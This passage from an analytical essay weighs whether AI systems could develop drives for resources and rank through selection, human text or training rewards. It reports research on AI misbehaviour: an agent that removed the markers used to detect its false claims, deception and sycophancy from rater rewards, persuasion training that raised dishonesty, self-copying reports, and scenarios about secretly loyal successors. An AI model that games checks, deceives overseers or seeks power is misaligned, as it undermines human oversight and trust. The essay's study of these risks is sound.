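One of Boudry's readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are friendlier to people than wolves are, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI might also keep some of its obedience at first. How long that obedience lasted would depend on whether obedient systems left as many copies as disobedient ones.

Imperfect control is a problem for breeders too. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that developers will have to judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a one in ten chance of revealing it. Once the agent's copies are doing a million tasks a day, they will cause about ten such disasters a day.

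Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without understanding what produced it. That is true, but a breeder who misses a vicious puppy has one dangerous dog, while a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy.

### Does deception show that selection has begun?

The April paper cites signs of deception in language models as evidence that breeders may be unable to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models are mostly continuing stories as their training texts would. If selection were responsible, deceptive systems would have had to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations. He believes the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models that deceive people.

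In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives AI systems influence over people. They add that systems might use this influence to gain new abilities, including reproduction with inherited differences.

Boudry replies that the word "deception" is misleading here. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes does not know it is deceiving birds, but its genes spread because the trick works. He argues that a language model is different because nothing about its future copies depends on whether it fools anyone.

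Hendrycks notes that an AI system can win customers by merely appearing useful. If one version of a model convinces people that its wrong answers are right, and they rate it more highly, the company may release that version and build on it. Later models would then be based on that version partly because it fooled people. Still, evidence that a model sometimes deceives people does not show that selection caused the deception, or that the model deceives them to get resources.

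### How close is an ecosystem?

The April paper says some new methods are moving closer to an ecosystem, and its most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues introduced this system in 2025. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. At each step the system:

1. selects an agent from an archive;
2. has it propose and make a change to its own code;
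3. tests the new agent on programming problems;
4. adds it to the archive if it still works, so that it can have descendants of its own.

Over many rounds the best agent's score on one set of problems, SWE-bench, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. An agent's offspring inherit its changes, and agents with better scores are more likely to have offspring, so the system meets Lewontin's conditions.

Boudry says this selection is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. None of the agents copies itself outside the experiment. The three researchers place more weight on the agents' improving their own ability to make further improvements, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

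Both descriptions are accurate, because variation arises much as it does in an ecosystem, with no person designing the changes, while selection works much as it does in breeding. Selection could still favour behaviour that the breeders did not want. Zhang and colleagues asked one agent to reduce its false claims of having used a tool, and it scored well by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect those claims. Selection favoured getting past the test, as it had in Ofria's experiment.

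Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to make the question more precise. They propose checking an AI agent and the software around it for five properties:

- it can start copies or new instances by itself;
- instructions, memories, tools or other changes persist in later versions;
- something produces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
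- rewards, tests, popularity or survival favour some variants;
- it can act on its surroundings, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the second, third and fourth, but researchers control how it makes new agents and what those agents can access. An ordinary warehouse agent might have persistent memory and access to the company's computers, but no way to start copies of itself. If it could rent a computer and install a modified version there, it would be much closer to having all five. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each agent's lineage and prevent agents from renting computers or deploying themselves without supervision.

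In their July reply, Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to. They say this is not a result of evolution but could make an ecosystem possible. To evolve, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many copies they make. Most computer viruses have spread for decades without evolving, because they copy themselves without variation.

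In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", an event like the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always bred AI. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could emerge and could have done more to prevent them. They argue that when some experts fear the collapse of society, governments should act before the danger is certain. Boudry thinks this principle ignores what people would lose by giving up useful technology, but he supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents.

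### Would intelligent systems escape selection?

*The Selfish Machine* suggests that even AI systems free of human control might not undergo blind selection. Intelligent systems could plan their own successors, as people increasingly plan crops and livestock, and would have little reason to leave their future to chance.

Planning could also speed up evolution. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the April paper suggests that a language model might predict which abilities it needed to survive and copy itself, then find code that provided them. Bacteria can acquire resistance from unrelated bacteria, but they cannot search for it as such a model might.

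Selection would continue as long as several systems competed, even if they chose their successors intelligently. Suppose one system plans to make a few careful successors and another plans to make as many as possible and take the computers they need. Most systems in later generations will descend from the second unless something stops it. Planning would remove this pressure only if one system controlled all reproduction or the systems could enforce an agreement to limit it.

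### What developers select for now

At present, AI companies do most of the selecting, and some publish the behaviour they want. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, tells Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for its models' behaviour, says the models must not adopt self-preservation or the accumulation of computing power, data or other resources as goals of their own.

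These documents support Boudry's claim that developers want obedient systems. They are weaker evidence about what developers select for, because companies also choose models that do well on difficult tasks, and customers choose among the models companies sell. Neither document forbids an agent from asking its manager for more processors to do its job.

Suppose a warehouse manager compares two agents over 1,000 nights. One uses ten processors and finishes the schedule on time on 970 nights. The other asks for forty and finishes on time on 990. Each late schedule costs the warehouse £1,000, and each extra processor costs £1 a night. The second agent therefore saves £20,000 but uses £30,000 worth of extra processors. If the warehouse pays for them, the manager should choose the first agent. If head office pays, the manager will prefer the second. If most customers were in that position, developers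 could end up breeding agents that ask for more than their work is worth, without breaking their own rules.

Those agents might still have no drive for resources. Unlike a squirrel, an agent that can forecast orders can request processors when they will help and return them afterwards. If customers pay for idle processors, selection should favour the agent that plans well over one that always seeks more. If idle processors cost customers nothing, there is little selection pressure either way.

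## Do language models pick up the drives from human writing?

People have written a great deal about wanting promotions, fortunes and revenge, and a language model learns to predict that writing during pretraining. It might therefore acquire something like human ambition without working out that power is useful, and without competing to leave copies of itself.

### From predicting ambition to acting on it

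A language model can better predict what people in a text will do if it represents what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a pretrained model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has long wanted it himself. David protects his own chances by giving her a lukewarm reference. A model can continue such a story plausibly only if it keeps track of David's ambition and what he would do for it.

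A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, so being able to portray ambition doesn't make a model ambitious. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think what matters is which character the model usually plays. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*. Later training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant and which users mostly deal with. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

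On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is. Suppose that, early in training, a model treats the warehouse agent as 90 per cent likely to be a careful clerk and 10 per cent likely to be an empire-building director. Clerks pad 5 per cent of their requests for processors and directors pad 80 per cent. Training now rewards one padded request. The probability that the agent is a director rises to

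(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

The model would then be more likely to act like a director in other ways, such as by taking credit for a colleague's work. But if the instructions had told the agent to pad its request, a clerk and a director would both have done so, and the probability would have stayed at 10 per cent.

Real models have shown both effects. Researchers trained some models to write code with hidden security flaws, and in unrelated conversations the models then said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the training instructions openly asked for flawed code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They think it goes too far to say that training works exactly like such a calculation of probabilities, but that treating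 it as one predicts a good deal.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that later training is believed to select among them. He adds that a model does not necessarily choose its means, such as seeking power, purely by working out what would serve its ends. This counts against the simplest argument from instrumental convergence. An agent playing a conscientious clerk might ask for ten processors because such a clerk would, without calculating whether forty could help.

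Models also learn from less modest characters. Marks and colleagues expect that if AI systems behave dangerously, the causes will look familiar, such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. Ambition could resemble a human drive more closely than an instrumental goal does. Ambitious people often want more than they can use, so a model that consistently played an ambitious person might keep requesting processors after more of them had stopped helping.

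### Does the character come from people, and does it last?

Some of what models write is hard to explain unless they draw on human characters. Anthropic had no reason to reward Claude for writing as if it were human, but when someone asked it why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

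Models also draw on writing about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. This is evidence that the model draws on such stories when it has to invent a motive for an AI. It is not evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers supplied that premise.

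Better evidence comes from models' internal activity. In a 2025 study that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. Turning one pattern of internal activity up or down made the harmful behaviour stronger or weaker. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a type of character the model had already learned.

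A drive also has to last from one situation to the next, and the findings on this are mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem. Marks and colleagues report that models usually show no steady goals outside conversations, which suggests that the Assistant's wishes belong to the role the model plays.

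The exception is an experiment in which researchers wrote a message from a user offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating a dice probability, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. The researchers stopped the message before the result and had the model continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with other tasks, it tended to favour the outcome that led to the task Claude preferred.

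The Assistant's preference had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's role. The pretrained model underlying Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent, so the bias came from later training and not from human writing alone. If a preference against poisoning people can spread beyond the role in which a model learned it, a preference for power might too, though the experiment did not test for this.

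Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI system pursues. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, with no human games to copy, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when companies greatly increased the training that follows pretraining, but they think it could.

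### What models say they want

A seemingly simpler way to look for inherited drives is to ask the models. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write large numbers of test questions, including some about wanting resources or wanting to avoid shutdown. They found that larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and to keep their current goals. The models they tested are now several generations old. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices were more consistent with one another. A drive requires some consistency, because a model whose choices constantly contradicted each other could hardly have a lasting preference for anything. Consistency is not enough, though, since a model could choose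 consistently without caring about power.

The persona account suggests caution about such surveys, because asking a model what an AI wants also prompts it to draw on what AIs in books usually want, as the paperclip answer shows. It would be more informative to test whether the stated preference persists when the role changes and when acting on it means giving something up.

### Senior and junior copies

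*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, tested how models treat rank. It adapted a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues, in which American airmen judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each airman believed that his partner had a different military rank. Rank affected how readily the men deferred to their partners' judgments, although it has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

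Barkett replaced the airmen with two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each copy read the same film review and rated it from 0, completely negative, to 1, completely positive.
2. Each learned about its partner. In the main condition, one was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee".
3. Each saw both ratings.
4. Each could keep or change its own, after a reminder that accuracy mattered more than consistency.

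A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Barkett also ran the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, in place of the second copy. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model deferred.

| Partner | Labels | GPT-4.1-nano | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Senior and junior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
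| Another copy | Equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4.1-nano senior, partner junior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4.1-nano junior, partner senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8 | 75.4 |

When the two models were identical copies, the labels produced a gap of 35 percentage points. When GPT-4.1-nano was paired with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, the labels had an effect only when they favoured GPT-4.1-nano. Calling it senior roughly halved how often it deferred, while GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in about three quarters of trials whatever its label.

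When Barkett paired a stronger model with a weaker one and gave them equal labels or none, the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one, and neither model's instructions identified the model it was paired with. This fits poorly with Barkett's conclusion that real differences in ability outweigh labels because a weaker model has good reason to doubt itself when a stronger one disagrees. Mixed pairs may have high rates of deference because two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model, so both have more chances to defer. Two copies will often give a review the same rating, and then neither can move towards the other, which Barkett's measure counts as not deferring.

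In a pilot, Barkett described the partners only by credentials such as education and experience, and the gap between them was 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The large gap appeared once the instructions stated whose judgement should take precedence. Barkett infers that the models were mostly following instructions and not responding to social standing as people do. Their pretraining data may also have included accounts of Berger's experiment. The thesis's methods section gives 50 trials per condition, but its results section gives about 500.

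The experiment measures deference to a label in small models, not a wish for rank. No model could gain or lose rank, and none had to give anything up to stay senior. The results do show that models have learned how seniors and juniors behave towards each other, which an agent would need to know to seek status. An experimenter could test for a wish for rank by letting the junior copy take the senior label in exchange for a less accurate rating, and seeing whether it made the trade.

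### Changing what a model reads

All this evidence comes from models trained on nearly every kind of text, so it can't show which texts caused their behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different texts to test whether stories and articles about AI systems misbehaving make models misbehave.

The researchers trained four models, each on about 550 billion words and pieces of words. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the main collection. For the third and fourth, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The third model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes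 situations, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' aims or secretly loyal to the model's own. The bad option usually offered something that would help with many goals, such as survival or resources. About a third of the scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching invented documents, so these tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

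| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. The effect also lasted through the next stage of training, in which all four models learned to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one given good examples. Developers could get most of this benefit without starting again, by adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. That reduced bad choices after later training to about 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when the documents were present throughout.

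The bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by 6 points in familiar scenarios and not at all in new ones. After the later training, the model trained on them made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it.

A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 45 per cent is close to guessing. The ordinary model may have had no tendency to seek power and may just have learned little about what an AI assistant would do. However, the rate fell to 31 per cent when the researchers removed text about AI, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI pushes models somewhat towards the bad option. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, though, and these models were too weak to act as agents. The researchers also trained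 only one model of each kind on the full text, and did not use the long reinforcement learning on tasks that leading companies now rely on.

The experiment tests what models learn from writing about machines. The filtered model was still trained on writing about kings, tycoons and office rivals, yet it made bad choices less often than the unfiltered one. Stories about ambitious people therefore did not, by themselves, lead it to predict that an AI would grab power. Removing writing about ambitious people would test more directly whether models inherit human drives, but this would be very hard because such people appear in so much of what people write.

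### Modesty from the same books

Human writing records much more than ambition, including parents who give up careers for their children and folk tales in which greed ends badly. Heylighen argues that models absorb from such writing some of the values that programmers could not list, because most human values are implicit. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug his family. A model trained on millions of accounts of people eating and hugging has some information about these unstated wants.

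That argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI systems have no motive of their own to compete. If models can absorb human kindness from text without having a body to maintain, they can presumably absorb rivalry the same way.

The traits a model picks up depend partly on how common they are in its training text and partly on which character later training selects. Writing overrepresents ambitious people, because someone who quietly makes do with modest resources gives a novelist little to write about. But companies train the Assistant to be helpful and considerate, and people like that in books seldom crave power. The results with added documents suggest that a modest amount of text written to shape the model can outweigh a much larger amount of ordinary writing.

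Some useful kinds of restraint hardly appear in human writing. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with being switched off or modified, and working well alongside many copies of oneself. People have had little occasion to describe either, and fictional machines such as HAL 9000 set a poor example. A model could therefore learn human norms about sharing food but have only bad examples of how to respond to its own shutdown. Marks and colleagues want developers to write better examples, and they regard Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to do so.

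Much human restraint is also conditional. Foragers such as the Hadza and the Mbuti share and stay modest partly because their neighbours would object if they didn't. A model that learned from accounts of such people might become modest in every situation, or it might learn that people are modest when others are watching and can object. A warehouse agent would behave the same in either case while supervisors checked every request, but its behaviour would depend on which lesson it had learned when it had good reason to believe that nobody would look at the log.

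## Can the rewards used in training produce the drives?

Natural selection gave animals appetites for food, sex and often rank because pursuing these usually increased their fitness. If reinforcement learning works in a similar way, a model might come to want whatever usually led to reward in training, such as spare resources or victory over a rival, and still want it when it no longer leads to reward.

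### Wants that stand in for reward

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of search. Training searches for weights that score well on a measure the programmers chose, such as average reward. The resulting network may also search, by comparing possible plans and picking those that score well on a measure of its own. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Programmers don't write this second measure, which could be anything that happened to produce good results in training. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that aimed for the end of the level would have earned as much reward in training as one that aimed for the coin.

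Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why the network's own measure might be a stand-in for reward. First, stand-ins require less calculation. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. Second, a stand-in can be simpler to represent. Early humans could see and taste food, but they had no sensory information about DNA.

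Resources are a plausible stand-in for the reward. An agent can easily count its processors, and if having more of them helped with nearly every training task, an agent that liked having them would not need to work out each time whether they would help. Hubinger and colleagues note that a stand-in works only where its link to the reward is fairly stable.

Developers could weaken the link by adding training nights on which extra processors are useless and each one subtracts 0.01 points. An agent that requests thirty extra processors because it likes them would lose 0.3 points on each of those nights, so training should favour an agent that requests them only when they help.

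A trained network may also have no goals. Hubinger and colleagues think many networks are like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without trying to. They call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to hold up under close examination.

### Is a lifetime a better comparison?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that we should compare training with what one person learns in a lifetime. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks.) Natural selection shaped people's wants only indirectly, through genes that build a brain that can learn and some innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness. Each person then acquires particular wants through experience. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, much as experience changes a brain. Pope is one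 of the main researchers behind *shard theory*, which the interview podcast AXRP (2023) describes as focusing on what AI training and human learning have in common.

He adds that the human species evolved only once, whereas billions of people have learned what to want. When thinking about how AI systems will acquire values, he at first gave about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning and about 4 per cent to evolution. He later shifted a lot of weight to results from machine learning.

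Pope also thinks evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness. Selection can only favour a trait that varies, and none of our distant ancestors had the idea of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did. A language model is trained on text about its developers' aims, so it at least has the concepts they want it to value. But its training text also covers money and power, which it could come to value just as easily.

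People usually want things similar to those they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without them. But people do not simply pursue the reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits as strongly as possible if it also killed a family member.

People who enjoy sex but use contraception are the usual example of wants that no longer serve fitness. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope objects that these people learned what they want while growing up in a world with contraception, not in the ancestral environment. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two separately trained systems than one system in two situations. This objection weakens the example but not the idea that wants can outlast their usefulness, since Pope accepts that people keep pursuing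 what they learned to value even when something else would bring more reward.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success in evolutionary terms because it greatly increased the number of people. That is a reason to doubt that intelligent agents always end up working against the process that shaped them. But it doesn't suggest that they would lack acquisitive drives, because those drives may have contributed to humans' success.

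Whether training is more like evolution or a human lifetime, an agent might come to want resources if gaining them regularly led to reward. The two comparisons differ on how well developers could foresee this. If training resembles evolution, the agent might want almost anything that went along with reward, including things nobody thought to check, whereas if it resembles a human lifetime, developers could learn more by looking at what the agent was doing when it earned its rewards. An agent that always had ten processors and earned reward for good schedules would have had little chance to learn to like acquiring more. We also wouldn't expect it to want status, as people do, unless its training rewarded something similar.

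### Ranks among agents that know nothing of rank

Agents that have never read any human writing show more clearly what rewards can do by themselves. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks on the game of Chicken, which is closely related to Hawk–Dove. The program paired six agents at random. Each agent saw only which opponent it faced, then chose to fight or yield. The table gives the reward to the agent named at the left.

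| | Other agent yields | Other agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0 | −2 |
| Fights | 5 | −10 |

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate groups of agents, which settled into stable hierarchies. No agent was stronger than another, and none earned reward for rank as such. The researchers counted one agent as dominating another if it chose to fight at least 55 percentage points more often when the two met.

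Luck seems to have decided which agent ranked highest. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and 300 random draws from the 720 possible rankings of six agents would give about 245. Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a circle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. About 98 per cent of the possible patterns contain one, so circles would have been common if each pair had settled its relationship separately. An agent uses the same network against every opponent, so learning to fight one may have made it readier to fight the rest, as winning does in many animals.

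The hierarchies depended on agents recognizing their opponents. The more often Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identity with a random one, the weaker the dominance relationships became.

They also replaced some of the agents in trained groups with untrained newcomers. In groups with two experienced agents and four newcomers, typically about 80 per cent of the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the agents they had replaced, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The experienced agents treated each newcomer like the agent it had replaced, fighting it if they had dominated that agent and yielding if that agent had dominated them. A newcomer that replaced a high-ranking agent therefore met less resistance, which probably made it bolder towards the other newcomers too.

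The evidence that these hierarchies resemble those of animals is weaker. Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four hens and 20 groups of twelve mice, but they judged the similarity by eye, from graphs. In the hen comparison, they left out the groups of agents whose hierarchies contained circles. For the mouse comparison, they chose the learning speed that gave the closest match. With faster learning, the agents' ranks became unstable. The comparison shows that simple learners can produce something that looks like a pecking order, but not that hens and mice form theirs the same way.

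### Why a rank order does not need a desire for rank

The rewards explain the result even if no agent wants to rank above another. Against an opponent that always fights, an agent loses 2 points by yielding and 10 by fighting, so it learns to yield. Against one that always yields, it gains 5 by fighting and nothing by yielding, so it learns to fight. Once two agents have learned these roles, neither can score higher by changing its behavior alone.

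If the agents could not recognise one another, they would settle at fighting 5 times in 13, and each would lose about 0.77 points per meeting on average. In a settled pair, the dominant agent gains 5 and the subordinate loses 2, an average gain of 1.5 each. Rank therefore prevents much of the fighting. The lowest-ranked agent still does worse than it would without recognition, since it loses 2 points every time. It stays at the bottom because it would lose even more by resisting.

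The dominant agent has learned to fight particular opponents, which may be just a habit. To test for a drive for rank, researchers would have to give the agent another way to gain rank and see whether it used that too. This experiment could not test for one because the game of Chicken offers only two actions. If the researchers stopped the agent's training and then made fighting worthless, it would keep fighting, but only because its weights could no longer change.

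### Fighting over apples

An earlier experiment shows more clearly how aggression can arise as a way to get resources. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents in a game called Gathering. Each earned 1 point for every apple it collected, and a new apple appeared after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, which earned no points, but two hits removed its rival from the game for a while.

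After 40 million steps of training, agents fired at their rivals more often when apples were scarcer and when a hit removed the rival for longer. An agent that can already pick apples as fast as it can move gains little by removing its rival, and it wastes time aiming. When apples are scarce, removing the rival lets the agent take the rival's share too. Monkeys have similar reasons to fight over a fruit tree but not over leaves.

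The agents treated each other as part of their surroundings and did not reason about what the other was learning, so their aggression could develop without anything like hostility. In a second game, Wolfpack, the same kind of agents hunted prey, and when one made a capture, its partner shared the reward if it was nearby. The agents hunted together more when joint captures brought a larger reward. The learning method therefore has no general tendency to produce aggression, and what the agents learned depended on what each game rewarded.

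Both experiments follow an older style of AI research, in which small networks learn a single game from scratch. Researchers still use Gathering, but in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the strategies that the agents follow. A language model has already been trained on text about sharing, revenge and pecking orders, so an aggressive strategy it writes could come from that text as well as from the rewards. The small networks had no such training, so they are better evidence that rewards alone can be enough.

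### Is flattery the opposite of dominance?

The language models most people use were rewarded in training when human raters preferred their answers. Raters may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it agrees with them, so training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic assistant might praise a warehouse manager's plan even though it can work out that the lorries will not fit through the gate.

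Heylighen describes chatbots' flattery of users as "the opposite of selfish, dominant, or competitive". He still sees a danger in it, because it can confirm a disturbed person's delusions and make them more extreme.

Flattery differs from dominance, since the flatterer threatens nobody, but it is not clearly the opposite of seeking status. People who want prestige depend on the good opinion of others, and many work hard to please them. A courtier may flatter a king because he wants a province to govern. An agreeable assistant that yields to a user in one exchange may likewise gain influence over later ones, because a user who trusts it may give it more to do.

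A sycophantic model may have a habit of agreeing, with no goal behind it. It may instead seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Or it may have a drive for approval, in which case it would seek praise even from someone whose opinion could not affect it. A drive for approval would still not be a drive for status, because approval need not be relative. A model with only a drive for approval would have no reason to act differently if every other model received just as much.

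Raters often compare two answers and reward the better one. The model writes each answer without being able to interfere with the other, so it can win only by making its own more appealing. The agents in Gathering, by contrast, could remove their competitor, and they learned to do it. A reward for coming first should therefore produce attacks on rivals only where the agent has some way to harm them.

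### Winning an audience

Competition can still do damage when rivals cannot touch each other. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over audiences in three settings: selling products, running for election and posting about the news. They used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children, has become a name for competition that harms everyone who takes part.)

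For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty people with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model to write more like the winning messages, and the second also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

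El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check new messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage GPT-4o flagged before and after training by the second method.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| False information in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
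| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| False information on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in false information on social media, is Qwen's increase from about 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two versions of Llama, each trained by a different method.

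Dishonesty did not always go with success, either. Qwen misrepresented more products for almost no gain, as its sales pitches beat the original model's only about 50.5 per cent of the time. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less false information. Competition may therefore reward dishonesty in some markets and accuracy in others, depending on what the audience likes and can check.

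The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), so the persuasive skill it had learned also worked on people, at least when they had no money at stake.

The experiment is better evidence that rewarding models for approval can make them less honest than that it makes them want approval. Training made winning messages more likely, and some of those messages won by exaggerating. But a model can learn to exaggerate without caring whether anybody buys, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models wanted an audience.

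### Building the drives in

Developers could also give an agent a drive for status on purpose. Suppose two agents earn scores of x and y for running their warehouses, and the first agent's reward in training is

x + w(x − y),

where w is the weight that the developers give to doing better than the other agent. If w is zero, the agent has no reason to care about its neighbour. Now suppose it can block a shared loading bay, which costs it 1 point and its neighbour 5. Its reward changes by −1 + w(−1 + 5), or 4w − 1, so blocking the bay pays whenever w is more than a quarter. An agent trained this way might learn to sabotage its neighbour even though the company would lose 6 points each time.

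Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, thinks human social drives have a somewhat similar source. In his account, most of the brain learns from experience, while older parts, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate rewards for things such as food, company and the good opinion of others. A child would then enjoy being respected without having to learn to, though she would still have to learn what earns respect at her school.

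If Byrnes is right, the builders of a brain-like AI could copy the part of the brain that learns and write the rewards themselves. They could leave out the pleasure of outranking others, and the AI would not acquire it merely by becoming intelligent. But leaving out all the social rewards would also remove the ones behind compassion and guilt, and Byrnes worries that the AI could then be ruthless. To copy only those rewards, the builders would need to know how the brain produces them, and brain researchers cannot yet write that as a program. Those rewards may also be hard to separate from the competitive ones, since wanting others' good opinion can make people generous or vain.

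An agent given no reward for rank could still seek rank as a means to something else, or learn to want it because it often led to some other reward. Current language models also differ from the AI Byrnes has in mind, because they learn from human writing before they are trained with rewards. They could learn to imitate a drive that their developers never included in the reward.

The drives would be much harder to leave out of a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one. An accurate emulation of an ambitious lawyer would include the circuits and memories that made her ambitious, so the emulation would presumably still want to become a judge. Evolution would have produced her drive for status, and the engineers would have copied it without needing to understand it.

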